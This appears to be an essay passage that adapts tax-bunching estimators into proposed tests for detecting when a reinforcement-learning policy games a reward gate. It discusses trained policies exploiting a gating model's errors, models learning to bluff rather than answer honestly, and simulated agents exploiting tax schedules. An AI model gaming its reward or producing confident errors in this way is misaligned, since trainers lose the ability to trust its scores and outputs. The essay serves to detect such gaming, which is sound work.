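Each taxpayer chooses an income separately, but one policy answers every prompt, so an update that helps with one prompt also changes the answers to others. This could reduce friction if learning on easier prompts helps the policy pass harder ones. It could also change scores that are far from the cutoff, where the tax model predicts that a notch has little effect.

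The policy also isn't given the reward schedule. A taxpayer can look up the threshold and move straight to it, while the policy has to sample outputs on both sides before training can pick up the difference in reward. People may also respond to a threshold for reasons other than money. Alosa describes Seibold's research on 644 discontinuities in German pension benefits, in which official retirement ages had an effect seven times larger than financial incentives alone. A policy that isn't given the cutoff can't treat it as a target, though it might if the prompt stated it, as with a word limit.

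The training algorithm can also change the size of the jump. Taxpayers with the same income all face the same notch in rupees, but GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of each group. With a pass/fail reward, the difference in advantage between a pass and a failure is therefore 1/√(p · (1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that passes. This is 2 when half the group passes and about 10 when 1% does. Raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 5 doesn't change these advantages, so without a KL penalty the pile shouldn't grow with the jump in reward. With a KL penalty outside the normalization, the effective J/β depends on the pass rate and changes during training.

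### The closest work in machine learning

Economists have also used bunching methods outside taxation, in areas such as education, regulation and private prices, as Kleven (2016) describes in *Bunching*. No published study appears to have applied a notch model to a reward gate or to a trained policy's scores.

The nearest experiment on taxes found a different response. *The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning to train simulated workers and the tax policy they faced. Each episode had ten tax periods, and the workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their total tax under schedules with lower rates at the top.

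Alternating between low and high incomes can reduce total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 of income in each period and 10% on the rest. Earning 100 in each of two periods costs 80 in tax, while earning nothing in one and 200 in the other costs 50. A later version of *The AI Economist* (2021) reports that the workers didn't do this under the progressive US federal schedule. The experiments show that trained agents can learn to exploit a payoff schedule, but the workers gained by varying their incomes between periods, not by bunching at a threshold. A reward gate applies to each response separately, so a policy can't gain in the same way by trading one response off against another.

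*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) comes closer to the economists' method, because it uses measurements made before training to predict a change in behaviour. It predicts that reinforcement learning turns a model from honest answers to bluffing at a payoff ratio of 1/p, where p is the model's success rate before that training. In one model, raising p from 0.77 to 0.86 lowered the predicted ratio from 1.30 to 1.16. Honesty broke down near the predicted ratios, although some runs stayed honest below them. But the experiments varied the payoffs, so they don't test whether a policy's scores cluster beside a fixed cutoff.

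## Can bunching measures detect threshold gaming in a trained model?

Bunching measures could probably detect whether a trained model's scores cluster at a reward threshold, and they would need fewer assumptions than they do for taxpayers. Economists have to estimate how incomes would be distributed without the threshold, whereas a trainer can sample the reference policy and measure its scores directly. But gate scores alone can't show whether the outputs near the cutoff are good, so detecting gaming also requires a second scorer. Any such test for a trained policy is still a proposal.

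### The bunching estimator

The bunching estimator measures how many more people are at a threshold than would be there without it. The usual version comes from Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, a study of Danish tax records. Economists sort incomes into narrow bins and count the people in each. They leave out the bins around the threshold, fit a polynomial to the remaining counts, and use the curve to predict how many people would otherwise be in the excluded bins. The excess mass is the actual count in those bins minus the predicted count.

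*Introduction to the bunching Package* (Mavrokonstantis, 2022) analyzes simulated earnings with a kink at 10,000, where the tax rate rises from 0 to 20%. The bins are 50 wide, and the fit uses 20 bins on each side of the kink. The bin at the kink holds about 630 more people than the predicted 345, an excess of 1.82 times the predicted count. It therefore includes everyone who would have earned up to 1.82 bins, or about 91, above the kink. Reducing earnings by 0.9% in response to a 20% tax gives an elasticity of about 0.046.

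At a notch, the far edge of the gap beside the pile can be hard to see, so the package widens the excluded window until the missing mass in the gap equals the excess mass in the pile.

The method assumes that people move in only one direction and not too far, and that the distribution without the threshold would be smooth enough to extrapolate. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* explains both assumptions for newcomers. Economists usually check the result by changing the window and the polynomial.

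### Why one pile has many explanations

Suppose 1,000 extra people have incomes at a threshold. If 100 people per 1,000 rupees would otherwise have earned just above it, the extra people came from up to 10,000 rupees above it. If 200 would have, they came from up to only 5,000 rupees above it. Nobody can count these people at their original incomes, because they have already moved to the threshold.

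Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, prove that this problem is general. The size of the pile gives one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the distribution of preferences. Any positive elasticity can explain whatever incomes economists observe around a kink, if the right number of people wanted incomes in the hidden range. In one example, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all produce the same incomes. If preferences vary smoothly, a pile shows that people respond to the tax, but not how strongly.

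The size of a pile at a notch has the same ambiguity. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) proves that the width of the gap can determine the elasticity under the standard utility function. But real data don't have the clean gap this requires.

For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the unseen distribution can rise or fall. This restricts how many people could have been in the hidden range, which sets a minimum and maximum for the elasticity. For an American tax credit, the usual method gives an elasticity of 0.43, but it could be as low as 0.34 under a conservative limit on the slope. Among married self-employed people, the usual method gives 1.10, while a model that also uses personal characteristics gives 0.72.

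A smaller kink leaves a narrower hidden range to make assumptions about, but it also produces a smaller pile, which is harder to measure. Huang (2026) works out this trade-off in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* and notes that the pile determines the elasticity if the distribution without the kink is known.

### When people can't hit the target exactly

Real piles are usually spread out. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, explain this by supposing that people choose from a limited set of incomes, such as those from the jobs or shifts on offer. Someone aiming for the threshold takes the best available option near it. This produces a tent-shaped pile at a kink and a lopsided one at a notch, where the unfavoured side has a thinned-out region instead of an empty gap.

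The usual estimator can badly underestimate the elasticity here because some of the bunching falls outside the excluded window. The curve is then fitted to that bunching as if it were normal data, and comes out too high. In some simulations, the estimated elasticity was up to 50% too low, and the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more than 90% of the time. The estimator still works if economists know the distributions that each tax rate would produce alone.

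Correcting for friction can also lead to overestimating the elasticity. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) found this in an earlier version of the paper, when they took data with this kind of friction and applied Kleven and Waseem's correction for people who stay on the wrong side of a notch.

### What a trainer can observe

A trainer can run the reference policy on the trained policy's prompts, score its outputs with the same gating model, and use those scores in place of the fitted curve. A curve fitted to the trained policy's own scores would be unreliable, because training can change even scores far from the cutoff and leave no unaffected region to extrapolate from.

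The trainer can also change the gate and train again. A longer version of the identification paper, by Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), shows that two tax schedules can identify the elasticity if preferences stay the same under both and some people face different tax rates. Economists have to assume that preferences are stable, but a trainer can keep the reference policy, prompts and quality score fixed. Separating the gate's effect from chance would still take several runs with each gate.

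Bunching that follows a threshold when it moves is much stronger evidence of gaming than bunching at one fixed threshold. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (Lu, Wang and Xie, 2024) studies a Chinese health insurance programme that stopped reimbursing outpatient spending above 600 yuan a year in 2011 and above 800 yuan in 2012. The bunching moved with the cap. The estimated response was 174 yuan at the real cap, but only 1 yuan at the old 600-yuan threshold in 2012. Members of a separate programme with much higher caps did not bunch at either threshold.

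### A test for hugging

The simplest test compares the near-cutoff share between policies, which is the share of passing outputs that lie within a small distance above the cutoff. In the earlier normal example, with a distance of 0.25, the reference policy's share is 33% simply because the density falls in the tail. The best policy's share is 57% at c/β = 2 and 73% at c/β = 4.

A higher share doesn't show that the gate caused the bunching. Suppose the trainer removes the gate and rewards only quality, and quality keeps rising as the gate score falls. At c/β = 2, only 0.13% of the best policy's outputs would reach the old cutoff, but 57% of those would be within 0.25 of it, the same share as with the gate. Above the cutoff, both policies reweight the reference policy's outputs by exp(h/β), so their passing outputs have the same distribution.

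An edge ratio can separate the two cases. It divides the number of outputs within 0.25 above the cutoff by the number within 0.25 below it. The table shows how much training multiplies this ratio, with H/β = 5 wherever there is a gate:

| Policy | Near-cutoff share | Edge ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 1 |
| Gate, no conflict | 33% | 148 |
| Gate, c/β = 2 | 57% | 118 |
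| Gate, c/β = 4 | 73% | 96 |
| No gate, c/β = 2 | 57% | 0.6 |
| Every score raised by 1 | 20% | 1.3 |

The edge ratio shows whether the gate is having an effect, and the near-cutoff share shows whether passing outputs have moved towards the cutoff. Hugging caused by a conflict at the gate should raise both measures. The last row shows that a general improvement in scores can lower the near-cutoff share, so such an improvement could hide some hugging.

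A placebo cutoff, a score where the reward doesn't jump, provides a check. With the real cutoff at 1 and c/β = 2, the share of outputs above a placebo of 1.5 that fall within 0.25 of it rises from 40% to 62%. A trainer who looked only at this share would seem to find hugging there too. But the edge ratio at 1.5 is multiplied by only 0.6, so there is no sign of a jump.

The trainer could then move the real cutoff to 1.5 and repeat the run with the same quality scores. The edge ratio at 1.5 should be about 44 times the reference policy's, while the ratio at 1 should match the reference policy's. These figures are for the best policy, and a real run may fall short of them.

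The test needs enough passing outputs from the reference policy to estimate the share precisely. In the example, 10,000 samples would include about 1,590 passes, so the 33% share would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the reference policy passed only 0.1% of the time, 10,000 samples would include about 10 passes, and the standard error would be about 15 points.

Small counts also make the usual confidence intervals misleading. Huang shows that a standard interval shrinks to zero width when a sample contains nobody at the threshold, as if the answer were certain. Exact binomial intervals avoid this, so they would suit a well-trained policy with very few outputs just below the gate.

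### Other causes of a pile

Pooling prompts can create a pile even when no prompt has any hugging, as the comparison with tax notches showed. Suppose the reference policy passes an easy prompt 90 times in 100, with a tenth of those passes near the cutoff. It passes a hard prompt 2 times in 100, with half of those passes near the cutoff. The pooled near-cutoff share is 11%. If training raises the passes to 100 on the easy prompt and 80 on the hard one, without changing either prompt's share, the pooled share rises to 28%. The trainer should compare the policies prompt by prompt, or weight each prompt's share under the reference policy by how often the trained policy passes that prompt.

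Rounding can also make scores pile up at the cutoff. If a judge model gives whole-number scores out of 10 and the cutoff is 8, every output that scores 8 is exactly at the cutoff. In one of Mavrokonstantis's simulations, the threshold was a round number and many people reported round earnings. The estimated excess fell from 1.88 to 0.67 once the fitted curve allowed for spikes at round numbers.

The reference policy's scores should contain the same spikes, so comparing the two policies removes much of this problem, though some of it will remain if the judge rounds differently on the trained policy's text. A placebo cutoff should be as round as the real one, because scores may cluster at 0.8 but not at 0.73. The window also has to cover at least one full step of the judge's scale.

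Retraining the gating model can move the pile without any change in the outputs. If the new model scores everything 0.05 higher, a pile that was just past the cutoff will appear 0.05 further up. Each checkpoint's outputs and the reference outputs should therefore be scored with the version of the gating model in use at that checkpoint before they are compared. A pile can also remain after its threshold moves. Mavrokonstantis describes earnings that stay bunched at an old kink after the government moves it, and a policy might similarly keep producing outputs suited to an earlier gating model.

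### Is it hugging or gaming?

The trainer can rescore the outputs bunched at the threshold with a model that wasn't used in training, to check whether they are acceptable or only overrated by the gating model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses a similar check, choosing answers with one reward model and scoring them with a separate "gold" model.

The second scorer will probably give some of the window's outputs a score below the cutoff even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit anything. Gate scores contain errors, and some outputs passed only because of errors in their favour. The reference policy's outputs in the same window have this problem too, so they provide the baseline. If the second scorer puts 10% of them below the cutoff, compared with 20% of the trained policy's, the extra 10 percentage points would suggest that the trained policy has learned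 to exploit the gating model's errors.

The second scorer may share those mistakes, in which case the two rates could match despite the gaming. Human labels would be a better check, and the trainer wouldn't need many. With 200 labelled outputs from each policy, the difference between rates of 10% and 20% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The labels should also cover outputs far above the cutoff, because a policy that has learned to produce confident errors may show no bunching just above it.
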